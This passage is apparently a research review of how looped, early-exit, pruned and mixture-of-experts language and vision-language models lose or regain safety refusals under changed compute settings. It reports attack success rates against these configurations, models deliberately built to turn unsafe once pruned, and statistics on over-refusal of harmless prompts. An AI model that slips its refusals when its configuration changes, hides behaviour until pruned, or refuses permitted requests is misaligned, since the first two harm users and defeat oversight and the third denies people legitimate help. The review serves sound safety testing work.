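Adversarial prompts made for one depth often worked at others. Against the released Ouro-1.4B, the three kinds of prompt succeeded 50% to 74% of the time at the depth they were made for and 42% to 55% of the time at other depths. After one form of safety training, Ouro-2.6B running three loops was slightly more vulnerable to prompts made for two loops than to prompts made for three. Testing a depth only with prompts made for it can therefore understate the risk at that depth. For a model with four depths,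 testing the prompts made for each depth at every depth takes sixteen sets of results.

### Training for several depths

Standard safety training scores only the last loop's output, and its effect on earlier loops is hard to predict. Azizi and colleagues trained Ouro-1.4B this way on 1,200 harmful prompts paired with refusals, plus ordinary instructions and maths problems. When the model ran only one loop, its compliance with harmful prompts fell from 27.0% to 0.9%, but it also refused 86.5% of harmless prompts. Its refusal gap was 0.118, worse than the released model's 0.264. Weighting the loops by the exit gate's probabilities gave a smaller gap still, of 0.066.

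The proposed remedy, a random-loop loss, picks one of the four loops at random for each training example and scores the output there, so the model has to learn refusals at every depth. At one loop, the refusal gap rose to 0.399, with harmful compliance at 0.8%. Three training runs gave gaps between 0.371 and 0.520, compared with 0.024 to 0.118 for standard training. Maths accuracy at full depth averaged 75.0% over the three runs, compared with 78.3% for the released model, but 120 problems are too few to establish a difference that small.

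Wang and colleagues' method, SafeBridge, changes the architecture as well as the training. It has four main parts:

1. Loops 2, 3 and 4 each receive a small set of weights of their own, which rescale and shift the output of every layer.
2. A connection carries the state after loop 2 directly to one or both of the later loops, because an earlier loop had appeared safer.
3. Training raises the probability of answers labelled safe and lowers that of answers labelled unsafe, with extra weight on whichever loop is doing worst.
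4. A penalty applies if an answer's safety score falls from one loop to the next.

The extra weights make the model only about 0.02% larger, though training also changes the original weights. Averaged over all depths, the rate of harmful answers to adversarial prompts fell from 50.4% to 4.6% on Ouro-1.4B and from 65.7% to 9.9% on Ouro-2.6B. Preference training, a common method that teaches a model to favour one answer over another, lowered the rates to 21.1% and 44.9% when applied only at the last loop.

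Both remedies leave the model refusing many harmless requests. The table gives percentages for Ouro-1.4B on plain prompts. The two studies used different prompts and judges, so each remedy is best compared with the released model in the same study.

| Study and version | Outcome | 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azizi and colleagues, released | Harmful help | 27.0 | 23.6 | 11.7 | 7.9 |
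| | Harmless refused | 40.0 | 15.1 | 12.0 | 15.0 |
| Azizi and colleagues, random loop | Harmful help | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| | Harmless refused | 58.5 | 27.5 | 20.5 | 17.6 |
| Wang and colleagues, released | Harmful help | 25.9 | 39.3 | 26.9 | 24.4 |
| | Harmless refused | 14.4 | 7.6 | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| Wang and colleagues, SafeBridge | Harmful help | 15.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| | Harmless refused | 5.6 | 51.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 |

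Running two loops halves the computation, but at that depth random-loop training nearly doubles the refusals of harmless prompts, and SafeBridge refuses about half of these prompts. Wang and colleagues correctly describe SafeBridge's over-refusal as comparable to that of another safety method, but that method also performs poorly, refusing 62.8% at the same depth. SafeBridge is weakest at one loop, a depth its training did not score. Wang and colleagues measured general ability only at four loops.

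Random-loop training has a similar drawback on Huginn. It kept harmful compliance at or below 4.0% at every depth tested, from 1 to 32 loops. But at four or more loops, the refusal gap was smaller than with standard training (for example, 0.379 against 0.453 at four loops). At one loop the gap was 0.003, so the model no longer distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones.

Training at every loop is not enough by itself. Wang and colleagues also tried preference training with the loss averaged over all four loops, and it worked no better than training the last loop alone. Picking a loop at random for each example gives the same training signal on average, so the better result with the random-loop loss probably comes from the training examples, in which Azizi and colleagues paired every harmful prompt with a refusal. In 44% of the preference pairs that Wang and colleagues used, both answers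 were unsafe, so the model was trained to favour an unsafe answer. When they removed the part of SafeBridge that uses safety labels, harmful answers in a smaller test rose from 4.4% to 20.8%, a larger increase than from removing any other part.

Some of the apparent differences between methods may come from the scoring. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a model with ordinary preference training wrote a short plan for a harmful answer, identified it as unsafe and declined to continue. The classifier counted this as a successful attack. A partial plan can be harmful, but it is a different failure from a full answer, and training that encourages such plans will look worse on this measure.

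### Which released models have adjustable depth

Users can set the depth of both model families that Azizi and colleagues tested. With Ouro, they can fix the number of loops or change the gate's threshold. Huginn's developers presented the number of repetitions as a budget that users choose when they run the model.

Looped models cannot always run with fewer passes. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model, runs a stack of 22 layers twice. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language-model architectures, explains that its developers settled on two passes because more brought barely any gains and made training much slower. Unless the model was also trained to answer after one pass, stopping there might leave it with no usable output.

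Information about the largest commercial models comes mainly from press reports. Around the start of September 2026, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth. According to a forum post titled *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, the article likened the approach to Huginn's. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues criticised the article for causing undue alarm. They said the company had limited its use of looping so that people could still read the model's reasoning. Raschka calls looping a tiny change to the architecture and points out that reusing layers does not by itself hide written reasoning.

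That dispute is about whether people can monitor what the model is doing. It doesn't settle how many loops Astra runs or whether the number varies between requests. If the number is fixed, an operator can't choose a shallower setting. If it varies, safety testers would need to record the depth used for each answer and repeat the harmful and harmless prompts at the lowest depth the service allows.

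## Vision-language models fed from an earlier image layer

Azizi and colleagues found that running a looped language model at reduced depth can remove refusals. Researchers at the University of California, Riverside, showed that in models that answer questions about pictures, refusals can also disappear when only the image encoder stops early and the language model runs in full.

### From a picture to an answer

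A vision-language model takes a picture and some text and writes an answer. LLaVA-1.5, an open model of this kind, works in three steps:

1. An image encoder called CLIP cuts the picture into small squares and represents each square as a list of numbers. Its 24 layers transform these lists, known as features, one layer after another.
2. A small network, the projection, converts the features from one chosen layer into the form in which the language model represents words.
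3. The language model, Vicuna-7B, processes the converted features together with the user's text and generates the answer.

If eₗ(image) stands for the features after layer l, P for the projection and L for the language model, then

answer = L(P(eₗ(image)), text)

Designers choose layer l before training and keep it fixed. *Rethinking Visual Layer Selection in Multimodal LLMs* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains that LLaVA models use the second-to-last layer. Any training that includes images, whether for general ability or safety, then uses features from that layer alone.

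Every layer produces lists of the same length, so the projection can take features from layer 9 instead of layer 23. An operator could therefore skip more than half of the encoder without retraining anything or getting an error message. This arrangement has no internal classifier or exit rule, and every picture leaves the encoder at the same layer.

### Forced runs from each layer

In *Unfair Alignment*, Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) took features from each encoder layer in turn and left the rest of the model unchanged. They first tested LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision, then added LLaVA-NeXT in an expanded version for a 2025 conference. Each test paired a harmful request with a harmless picture, such as a city skyline or a television. One set had 100 pairs, combining ten requests with ten pictures. LLaVA-1.5 refused to explain how to make a bomb when it used features from its usual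 layer, but began to comply when it used those from layer 9 or 15.

Bachu and colleagues measured harm in several ways. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, judged whether each answer was harmful, and the attack success rate is the share that it judged harmful. Three volunteers labelled a smaller sample without knowing which layer or version of the model had produced each answer. Perspective API, a tool for detecting abusive text, supplied a toxicity score. A reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, supplied a score that is higher for better answers. The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5 on the 100 pairs:

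| Measure | Layers 1–8 | Layers 9–16 | Layers 17–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, Llama Guard | 75.4% | 70.0% | 48.5% |
| Attack success, volunteers | 29.5% | 55.1% | 66.0% |
| Toxicity score | 8.2 | 12.9 | 11.0 |
| Reward score (higher is better) | 0.57 | −0.34 | −0.52 |

The early layers are worst according to Llama Guard, the middle layers according to the toxicity score, and the late layers according to both the volunteers and the reward model. On a second set that used everyday photographs, the volunteers found 39.7% of answers harmful for early layers, 83.3% for middle layers and 64.4% for late layers. The paper's conclusion that late layers are the safest is therefore based mainly on Llama Guard.

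Incoherent answers may explain part of the disagreement. Bachu and colleagues report that early exits sometimes produce incomplete or incoherent text. The layer-9 "bomb" recipe, for example, began with energy drink mix and dish soap. They also report that Llama Guard once classified a single Cyrillic letter as unsafe, so it may count some nonsense as harmful. The toxicity score, by contrast, reacts to individual words, so a refusal that repeated the harmful request scored 42, while "I'm sorry" alone scored 1.7.

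Early exits also damage ordinary ability. On a standard set of questions about photographs, LLaVA-1.5 was right about 25% of the time with early layers and 74% with late ones, so an operator who ran any normal test would probably reject the early layers. The late layers are a more realistic concern because the model still works with them. With layer 22, just before the usual one, LLaVA-1.5 gave advice on harassing women that it refused to give with the usual layer.

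None of the attack success rates is precise. Each volunteer labelled 200 answers. If these were spread evenly over both test sets, the three groups of layers, and the model before and after safety training, each percentage rests on about 17 answers. The volunteers agreed closely, but this does not make up for the small sample. Llama Guard judged more answers, but those in the main set were responses to only ten different requests.

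The measured attack success rate also depends on the classifier. In the 2024 version of the paper, LLaVA-1.5's rates were 50.0%, 46.6% and 21.4%, roughly 25 points below those in the table, while the toxicity scores were almost identical. This is most likely because Bachu and colleagues reused the same answers with a different version of Llama Guard. The order of the layers stayed the same, but an operator could not take either set of percentages as the true rate of harm.

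Llama 3.2 Vision behaved differently, with attacks succeeding mostly at the early layers of its 32-layer image encoder. In the 2024 results, the attack success rate averaged 13.7% over layers 1 to 10, 0.4% over layers 11 to 20 and 1.3% over the rest. The rate reached 58% at one early layer but never exceeded 2% at a middle layer. A tester who sampled only a few layers could easily have missed the problem. When fed from some middle layers, LLaVA-NeXT, like LLaVA-1.5, complied with a request it normally refused.

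### Unfamiliar features as an explanation

Bachu and colleagues attribute the lost refusals to unfamiliar inputs. The language model has learned to refuse harmful requests that come with image features from the usual layer. When the same request comes with features from another layer, the input is unlike anything in the model's safety training, and the model may not refuse.

Some evidence suggests that the early-layer features are a poor match for the rest of the model. Chen and colleagues trained a separate small LLaVA-style model on each of CLIP's 24 layers. On GQA, a test of questions about pictures, the model trained on layer 8 scored 46.1%, compared with 54.6% for layer 23. That gap is much narrower than the fall from 74% to 25% that Bachu and colleagues found without retraining. The two studies used different models and questions, and a retrained model can learn to guess answers from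 the wording of a question. Even so, the early layers seem to hold a good deal of information that an unretrained projection can't pass on.

It is less clear that unfamiliarity explains the harmful answers. If it were the only cause, harm should generally increase with distance from the usual layer. Llama Guard's figures for LLaVA-1.5 fit this pattern, but the volunteers' figures do not. The paper also treats Llama 3.2's middle layers as unfamiliar, yet they produced almost no harmful answers.

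Bachu and colleagues suggest that Llama 3.2 did better because its safety training included pictures, while LLaVA-1.5 inherited its refusals from a language model trained on text. This may well be right, but it makes their explanation harder to apply to LLaVA-1.5. If that model had no safety training with pictures, its safety training didn't include features from its usual layer any more than features from earlier ones, and the usual layer's features appeared only in its general training.

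Adding a picture can also weaken refusals when the layer is unchanged. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, attached the same blank white image to every request and used each model's normal settings. For LLaVA-1.5, attack success rose from 37% to 76%. A possible explanation, from *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (2025), is that adding a picture shifts the language model's hidden states so that an unsafe request looks more like a safe one. Features that convey little about the picture might act much like a blank image, whichever layer they come from.

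Results from LLaVA-1.5 are a poor guide to other models, because the blank image did not affect all models the same way. The image raised attack success from 48% to 81% in Pixtral, another open model, but made three of four commercial models refuse more often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 12% of harmless requests on sensitive topics without the image and 63% with it.

Bachu and colleagues did not test the harmful requests with no picture, or with a blank image run through every layer. Both controls would help to separate these explanations. If the blank image at the usual layer caused as much harm as a photograph at layer 15, the unfamiliar layer would have added little.

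### Safety training for one layer at a time

The remedy, layer-wise PPO, applies a common form of reinforcement learning to a chosen encoder layer. PPO stands for proximal policy optimisation. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The model receives a harmful request and a picture, with image features taken from layer l, and writes an answer.
2. The reward model scores the answer.
3. A second estimate, V, predicts the reward still to come from each point in the text. The difference between what happened and what V predicted is δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), where rₜ is the reward at token t, sₜ is the text so far and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. A weighted sum of these differences over the rest of the answer gives the token's advantage, A.
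4. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

PPO limits the size of each change by maximising

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where ρ is the token's new probability divided by its old one, and clip keeps ρ within the stated range. Suppose a token that helps the model refuse has A = 1, and its probability rises from 0.10 to 0.15. Then ρ is 1.5, but with ε = 0.2 it counts only as 1.2, so this round of training gains nothing by raising the probability further. A separate penalty discourages the model from moving far from its original behaviour. All of these changes go into a small set of extra weights in the language model.

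For comparison, Bachu and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to copy approved answers. The table gives attack success rates for LLaVA-1.5 on the 100 pairs, with training on a separate collection of harmful prompts:

| Judge and version | Layers 1–8 | Layers 9–16 | Layers 17–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, original | 75.4% | 70.0% | 48.5% |
| Llama Guard, supervised fine-tuning | 51.2% | 69.0% | 45.2% |
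| Llama Guard, layer-wise PPO | 45.2% | 47.5% | 21.3% |
| Volunteers, original | 29.5% | 55.1% | 66.0% |
| Volunteers, layer-wise PPO | 17.5% | 20.0% | 12.7% |

Layer-wise PPO helped at every depth according to both judges, while supervised fine-tuning did little for the middle and late layers. Bachu and colleagues report reductions of up to 48% in attack success and 33.64% in toxicity score. These appear to be relative reductions averaged over several tests, not maximums, since the table shows a 56% drop for the late layers under Llama Guard.

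Llama Guard still classified an average of 38% of the retrained model's answers as harmful, and the volunteers judged 17% harmful. The university's announcement of the work, *UCR researchers fortify AI against rogue rewiring* (Bernstein, 2025), nevertheless described the model as having "reliably refused" dangerous queries. Some improvements were only partial. When asked to design a website for making a gun, the retrained model replied that it was possible to make a gun in the city, which is less harmful than giving instructions but is not a refusal.

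The training seems to reduce ordinary ability only slightly at the layers that received it. Answers to everyday questions about photographs remained comparable. On 150 safe prompts designed to expose unnecessary refusals, the average refusal rate went from 4.7% to 4.0%. But that test identifies refusals by stock phrases, so it would not detect a useless answer that lacked them. The training also can't restore the accuracy lost by exiting early.

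Bachu and colleagues trained for each layer separately and did not report tests of one layer's training at another, so it is unknown whether a fix at one layer carries over to others. The extra weights belong to the language model, which processes features from whichever layer the operator selects, so training for layer 15 could improve or worsen the answers at layer 23. Bachu and colleagues leave training for all layers at once to future work and warn that it could weaken the protection at individual layers and reduce general ability.

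### Who would change the layer

The standard versions of these models do not exit early from the image encoder, and users of ordinary chat services can't select a layer. The saving would also be limited, because the encoder runs once per picture, while the language model runs again for every token of the answer. *FREE* (2025), an early-exit method for vision-language models, therefore puts the exits in the language model. *Skip-It?* (2025) describes other methods in which the image features enter the language model late or leave it early. The Riverside experiment ran the whole language model each time, so it gives no direct evidence about these designs.

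Bachu and colleagues reply that they are not proposing a new attack. They worry that developers may change the layer for speed or accuracy and assume that the old safety training still works. Amit Roy-Chowdhury, the senior author, told Bernstein that some skipped layers "turn out to be essential for preventing unsafe outputs".

Developers have reasons to use other layers. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, layer 18 scored 47.3% on a test of spatial relations and depth, compared with 44.3% for layer 23. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) combines features from three depths of CLIP, and *SPIDER* (2026), a method for saving computation, draws on layers 12 and 24. In *T-GEMS*, Presta, Stefanski and colleagues at Samsung added exits to CLIP itself for use on small devices. An exit after the fifth layer of one version removed about 52 million weights. They tested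 T-GEMS on image classification, without a language model.

Chen and colleagues trained each model on the layer it would use, and Presta and colleagues trained their exit modules, so the parts that receive features from those layers were trained on them. A model trained this way needs its own safety test, but the attack success rates from an unretrained LLaVA-1.5 can't predict the result. Those rates apply most directly when an operator changes the layer without retraining anything.

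Later research found that saving computation in other ways does not always make these models less safe. *Understanding and Mitigating Token-Pruning-Induced Vulnerabilities in VLMs* (2026) tested eight methods that reduce the number of image tokens passed to the language model. Methods that choose tokens by their apparent importance tended to make the models less safe, but discarding tokens at random did not. Methods that compress the image into a few new tokens lowered attack success, from 54% to 32% in one comparison. The paper concludes that the harm comes from how a method selects tokens, except at extreme settings, where the model loses so much information that it stops working properly.

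Removing weights had a more consistent effect. Li, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Safety Realignment*, set half of the weights to zero in six vision-language models, and the attack success rate rose in all six, by 2.8 to 15.4 percentage points. In Llama 3.2 Vision, it rose from 2.7% to 9.0%.

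## Pruned networks that keep their average score

Setting half the weights to zero made all six of those vision-language models less safe. Yet many pruned networks score almost as well as the originals on standard tests. Testing a statically pruned network can use every remaining weight, but the average score may not show which answers changed.

### Choosing what to remove

Each output of a layer is a weighted sum of its inputs, yᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ, and setting the weight Wᵢⱼ to zero deletes one term. Magnitude pruning deletes the weights closest to zero, on the assumption that they contribute least. But a small weight can still matter if its input is usually large. Wanda, a widely used method, therefore combines the two, as Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, explain:

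importance = |Wᵢⱼ| × ‖Xⱼ‖

where ‖Xⱼ‖ is the overall size of input j across a sample of text. Suppose one weight is 0.5 and its input has size 1, while another is 0.2 and its input has size 10. Their importance scores are 0.5 and 2. Magnitude pruning removes the second weight first, and Wanda removes the first. A third method, SparseGPT, also adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the missing ones.

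Setting scattered weights to zero does not necessarily make a model smaller or faster. Rath and Maliakkal measured no reduction in storage or response time on Apple hardware. Some chips can run a model faster when the zeros follow a regular pattern, such as two in every block of four weights. Proskurina, Metzler and colleagues (2026) used that pattern in *Debias-SparseGPT* and raised the speed of a Qwen model from 27.5 to 73.1 tokens per second.

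Dynamic pruning repeats the choice for every input. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *WINA*, keep the K inputs to a layer with the largest values of

|xⱼ| × ‖W₍ⱼ₎‖

where xⱼ is the current value of input j and ‖W₍ⱼ₎‖ is the overall size of the weights that multiply it. For example, let three inputs have the values 3, −1 and 0.5, and let their weights have sizes 0.1, 2 and 1. The products are 0.3, 2 and 0.5, so with K = 1 the layer uses only the second input. If the values for the next token are 0.1, 0.2 and 4, the products are 0.01, 0.4 and 4, and the layer uses only the third. According to *Resting Neurons, Active Insights* (2025), it is hard to find units that stay active on every input even when a model skips only 10% of them at a time. A tester of dynamic pruning therefore faces a very large number of paths.

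### Images on which pruned and unpruned networks disagree

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) looked for the individual images that pruning affects. They trained 30 image classifiers without pruning and 30 more at each of four pruning levels, removing the smallest weights gradually during training. For each test image, they compared the most common answer among the 30 unpruned networks with the most common answer among the 30 networks at a given pruning level. They called the image a pruning identified exemplar if the two answers differed. The method doesn't require correct labels, and using 30 networks reduces the influence of any single training run.

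The table gives their results for ImageNet, which has 50,000 test images in 1,000 classes. The last column counts the classes whose accuracy changed significantly more or less than overall accuracy did.

| Weights removed | Accuracy | Images with a different answer | Classes affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.46% | 1,819 (3.6%) | 68 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 2,193 (4.4%) | 170 |
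| 70% | 75.02% | 3,073 (6.1%) | 372 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 5,136 (10.3%) | 637 |

Removing half of the weights lowered accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points, but the loss was uneven. Some classes gained relative to the average, while others lost much more than those classes gained.

To find out what the images with differing predictions had in common, Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe 1,230 images without knowing which group each came from. Of the images with differing predictions, 44% required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the others. They also more often contained several objects (59% compared with 40%) and had a wrong or inadequate label (20% compared with 9%). Blur and similar damage were about equally common in both groups. The unpruned network also had difficulty with the images with differing predictions, classifying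 40% of them correctly, compared with 77% of the whole test set.

Many of the changed answers may therefore be switches between two defensible labels, such as "canoe" and "paddle", or between two wrong ones. Some would also have occurred without pruning. Storing the weights at 16-bit precision hardly affected accuracy, yet it changed the answers for 2,019 images, more than removing 30% of the weights did. A significance test at the 5% level would flag about 50 of 1,000 classes by chance, so the 68 classes flagged at the lowest pruning level are weak evidence. The figures for 70% and 90% pruning are much harder to explain by chance. Hooker and colleagues also found that heavily pruned networks lost more accuracy than unpruned ones on damaged images, which a test on clean images would not reveal.

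### Changed answers as a measure

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, applied a similar idea to language models. They count "flips", meaning answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. For N questions,

change in accuracy = (gained − lost) / N

flips = (gained + lost) / N

Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. After pruning, 50 of its right answers become wrong and 50 of its wrong answers become right:

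| | Right after pruning | Wrong after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 550 | 50 |
| Wrong before | 50 | 350 |

Accuracy is 60% both before and after pruning, but 10% of the answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. A user who relied on the 50 answers that are now wrong gets no benefit from the 50 corrected on other questions.

Gains can cancel losses, even though only some changed wrong answers land on the correct option, because wrong answers change more easily than right ones. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin between the model's first and second choices. On MMLU, the largest Llama 2 chat model had an average margin of 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so a small disturbance is more likely to change a wrong answer. When they rounded that model's weights to four bits, 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong answers changed.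 In the example, the 50 losses are 8% of the right answers. If 90 of the 400 wrong answers change and 50 of them become correct, the total stays the same. The other 40 move from one wrong option to another, and the flip count leaves them out. Including such changes raised the count on MMLU by 43%.

Dutta and colleagues mostly measured the effects of rounding, where accuracy changed by at most about 2% while flips reached 13.6%. They also pruned a Llama 2 model with Wanda. As they removed more weights, accuracy on MMLU barely changed at first while flips rose steadily. They accept that accuracy may be enough if the model's task closely matches the benchmark, but they argue that most models do many other things and that a compressed model should behave like the one it replaces.

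Counting flips requires questions with known answers. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, instead counts how often a model's most likely next token changes, whether or not the answer becomes wrong. Across 802 altered copies of 19 models, including pruned ones, this rate was close to the total variation distance between the original's and the copy's probabilities, averaged over tokens. The median ratio was 1.05, so an average distance of 0.04 implies that the most likely token changes roughly 4% of the time. The rule was less accurate on code for two of the models. It also estimates only how many tokens change, not which ones, so a small number of changes could include most of a model's refusals.

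### Refusal

Studies have found that pruning can either weaken or strengthen refusal. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) reports that magnitude pruning weakened refusals by amounts that depended on the type of safety training. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026), Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues found that removing whole layers from four small models lowered a combined score for refusing unsafe prompts and answering harmless ones. But in *Pruning for Protection* (2024), pruned Llama 2 and Vicuna models resisted adversarial prompts better than the originals and did about as well on benchmarks.

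The effect of pruning on safety depends partly on which weights are removed. Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, cite earlier evidence that removing as little as 3% of a model's weights can compromise its safety. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) describes a search for weights whose removal makes a model safer. Removing them cut unsafe answers from 24.2% to 4.3% in one Mistral model and from 15.8% to 3.8% in another, with a moderate rate of unnecessary refusals. In *Safety-Potential Pruning for Enhancing Safety Prompts Against VLM Jailbreaking Without Retraining* (2026), a Llama 2 chat model with half of its weights removed resisted 91.6% of attacks, slightly more than the original did with an added safety instruction. The same method raised Vicuna's resistance to only 6.3%.

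Apparent gains in safety can also come from lost ability, as with the looped models. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models*, removed 25% of the weights from three reasoning models and tested them with two sets of 50 adversarial prompts. Average harmfulness, on a six-point scale, changed by at most 0.22. It fell slightly in two of the models, mainly because their attempts to comply failed, and rose slightly in the third, QwQ-32B. Pruning also improved QwQ-32B's score on a set of competition maths problems, from 89.8% to between 93.4% and 94.6%. These results are weak evidence about plain harmful requests, because the first set of prompts was designed to defeat refusals and already drew harmful answers from the unpruned models.

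Pruning can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. In *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, Zhang and Lange (2026) found that heavily pruned models systematically refused ordinary smart-home commands, even after further training. Measuring the refusal gap would detect this problem.

For dynamic pruning, Patel and colleagues started from a method that runs a small part of the input a few layers ahead to decide which units to keep. They added a gate that compares the resulting activity with stored records from harmful and harmless prompts. If the activity is more like the harmful record, the model keeps the units that are most active on harmful prompts, since these may include those needed for refusing. (The paper's formula has the subtraction reversed, so as printed the gate would favour harmless prompts.) With 30% of units pruned, the gate raised refusals of adversarial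 prompts in all three models tested, in one case from 38% to 57%.

The experiment shows that the choice of units affects refusals, but it doesn't show how many refusals were lost to pruning. In their main table, Patel and colleagues give the unpruned model a perfect score by definition, so the table can't show an improvement from pruning either. The gate also makes testing harder, because a harmful prompt that it misses gets the ordinary, less safe pruning. A useful test would record whether the gate activated on each prompt and force it off on some of them.

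Researchers have also built models that behave well until someone prunes them, as in *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) and *All-in-One* (2026), or adds exits to them. Testing a model in one configuration therefore does not guarantee that it will behave well in another.

### Bias

Rath and Maliakkal tested three pruned models on more than 12,000 questions that can't be answered from the text provided. A typical question asks which of two people did something, and the right response is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. The table shows how often each model chose the stereotyped answer before and after pruning with Wanda, along with the change in perplexity, a common measure of language ability that rises when a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text.

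| Model | Unpruned | 50% removed | Change in perplexity at 50% | 70% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.5% | 6.5% | +46.5% | 33.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.2% | 51.9% | +3.5% | 40.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 14.9% | 14.4% | +27.6% | 38.1% |

Of the three models, only the one whose perplexity changed least became far more biased at 50% pruning, so an operator who relied on perplexity would have worried about the wrong model.

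The results at 70% pruning are harder to interpret. Rath and Maliakkal report that 47% to 59% of previously unbiased questions became biased, which they define as getting at least one stereotyped answer in five attempts. But a model that guessed at random among the three options would give at least one stereotyped answer on 1 − (2/3)⁵ = 87% of questions. Gemma's overall rate of 33.2% is also what guessing would give. Mistral's 51.9% at the lower pruning level is well above chance, so it is much better evidence of a learned stereotype.

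Proskurina and colleagues used similar questions and scored how often a model correctly answered "not stated". Removing a quarter of Llama-3.1-8B's weights by magnitude lowered its MMLU score only from 63.2% to 62.5%, but lowered its score on one bias test from 30.1% to 17.9%. Pruning with Wanda instead raised the bias-test score to 42.0% but lowered MMLU to 56.5%.

Even the positions of the zeros can change a pruned model's bias score. Proskurina and colleagues used SparseGPT to remove half of the weights from a Qwen model in two ways. When the method could place the zeros freely, the bias score rose from 73.2% to 78.4%. When it had to remove two weights from every block of four, the score fell to 28.5%. Adding 256 general conversations to the stereotyped sentences used to choose the weights raised that 28.5% to 42.5%. Reporting only that a model is "50% pruned" therefore leaves out much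 of what a tester needs to know.

Chen and colleagues found little harm from dynamic pruning with WINA. They used pairs of sentences that differ in whether they express a stereotype. A model with no preference between them scores 50%. Across four models and four pruning levels, scores for gender, race and religion moved closer to 50% in about three quarters of the comparisons, though mostly by a few points. But damage to a model can also push its score towards 50%. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on grade-school maths stayed at 49% with a quarter of its units skipped, then fell to 30% with half skipped and to 6% with 65% skipped. With 65% skipped, a score closer to 50% could simply mean that the model had lost much of its ability to tell sentences apart.

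### Reasoning

Knowledge tests can overstate how well a pruned model reasons. In *UniComp*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) removed half of Llama-3.1-8B's weights with Wanda. The model kept an average of 84% of its original score on knowledge tests but only 40% on reasoning tests, and its accuracy on grade-school maths fell from 76.8% to 19.5%. The damage was much smaller in Qwen-2.5-7B, where maths accuracy fell from 86.7% to 75.8%.

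Some of this loss comes from the sample text used to choose which weights to remove. *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction* (2025) compares three samples for removing half the weights of a small DeepSeek model. Maths accuracy was 35.6% with ordinary web text, 49.6% with maths questions alone and 66.4% when the sample included the model's own worked reasoning. When only 20% to 30% of the weights were removed, all three samples gave results close to the unpruned model's. Light pruning may even help a little. In *Revisiting the Effectiveness of LLM Pruning for Test-Time Scaling* (2026), an automatic judge scored a model's reasoning slightly higher after 20% of its weights were removed.

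At higher levels of pruning, the main fault is often that the model does not stop. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested pruned reasoning models on maths problems that the unpruned versions had solved. As the share of weights removed rose from 50% to 60%, the share of attempts that a 7-billion-weight model never finished rose from 3.8% to 16.8%, while wrong final answers rose only from 4.5% to 5.4%. At 60%, about 41% of the unfinished attempts already contained the correct answer, typically about an eighth of the way through, after which the model kept reconsidering or repeating itself. Quadrupling the length limit rescued very few of them. An accuracy score counts these attempts as failures of reasoning, and the extra text can use up the computation that pruning was meant to save.

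Nguyen and colleagues also gave the pruned models reasoning written by the unpruned ones. Where the original model had stopped, the 7-billion-weight model gave the end-of-reasoning marker a probability above 0.92, even with 60% of its weights removed. Felicio's method also compares models on shared text, so it could miss this fault, which appears once the pruned model continues from its own text.

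## Mixture-of-experts models and counting which parts a test has run

Dynamic pruning chooses a new set of units for every input. Mixture-of-experts models choose among much larger parts in a similar way, so most of their weights are not used on any one token. A tester can count which parts have run, as software engineers count which parts of a program their tests have run. This is easy for single experts but infeasible for whole paths through the network, and even a high count is weak evidence that the parts work.

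### How a router picks experts

Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model from Mistral, has 32 layers, each with eight sub-networks called experts. A router in each layer picks two experts for every token (*Mixtral of Experts*, 2024). It multiplies the token's hidden state by a learned matrix to score each expert, then keeps the two with the highest scores. Softmax turns those two scores into weights for combining the experts' outputs. If the three highest scores are 2, 1 and 0.9, the experts with scores of 2 and 1 run, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the expert with 0.9 does not run. If its score rose to 1.1, it would replace the expert with a score of 1 and receive a weight of 0.29. A slight change in the input can therefore change which experts run.

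Each layer's router picks two of eight experts, which allows 28 pairs. A token passes through 32 layers, so it could take any of 28³², or about 2 × 10⁴⁶, paths. There are only 32 × 8 = 256 experts, however, and a test needs few prompts to run most of them. Siddiky (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, recorded the routers' choices on 20 prompts. The average harmless prompt ran at least 210 of the 256 by itself.

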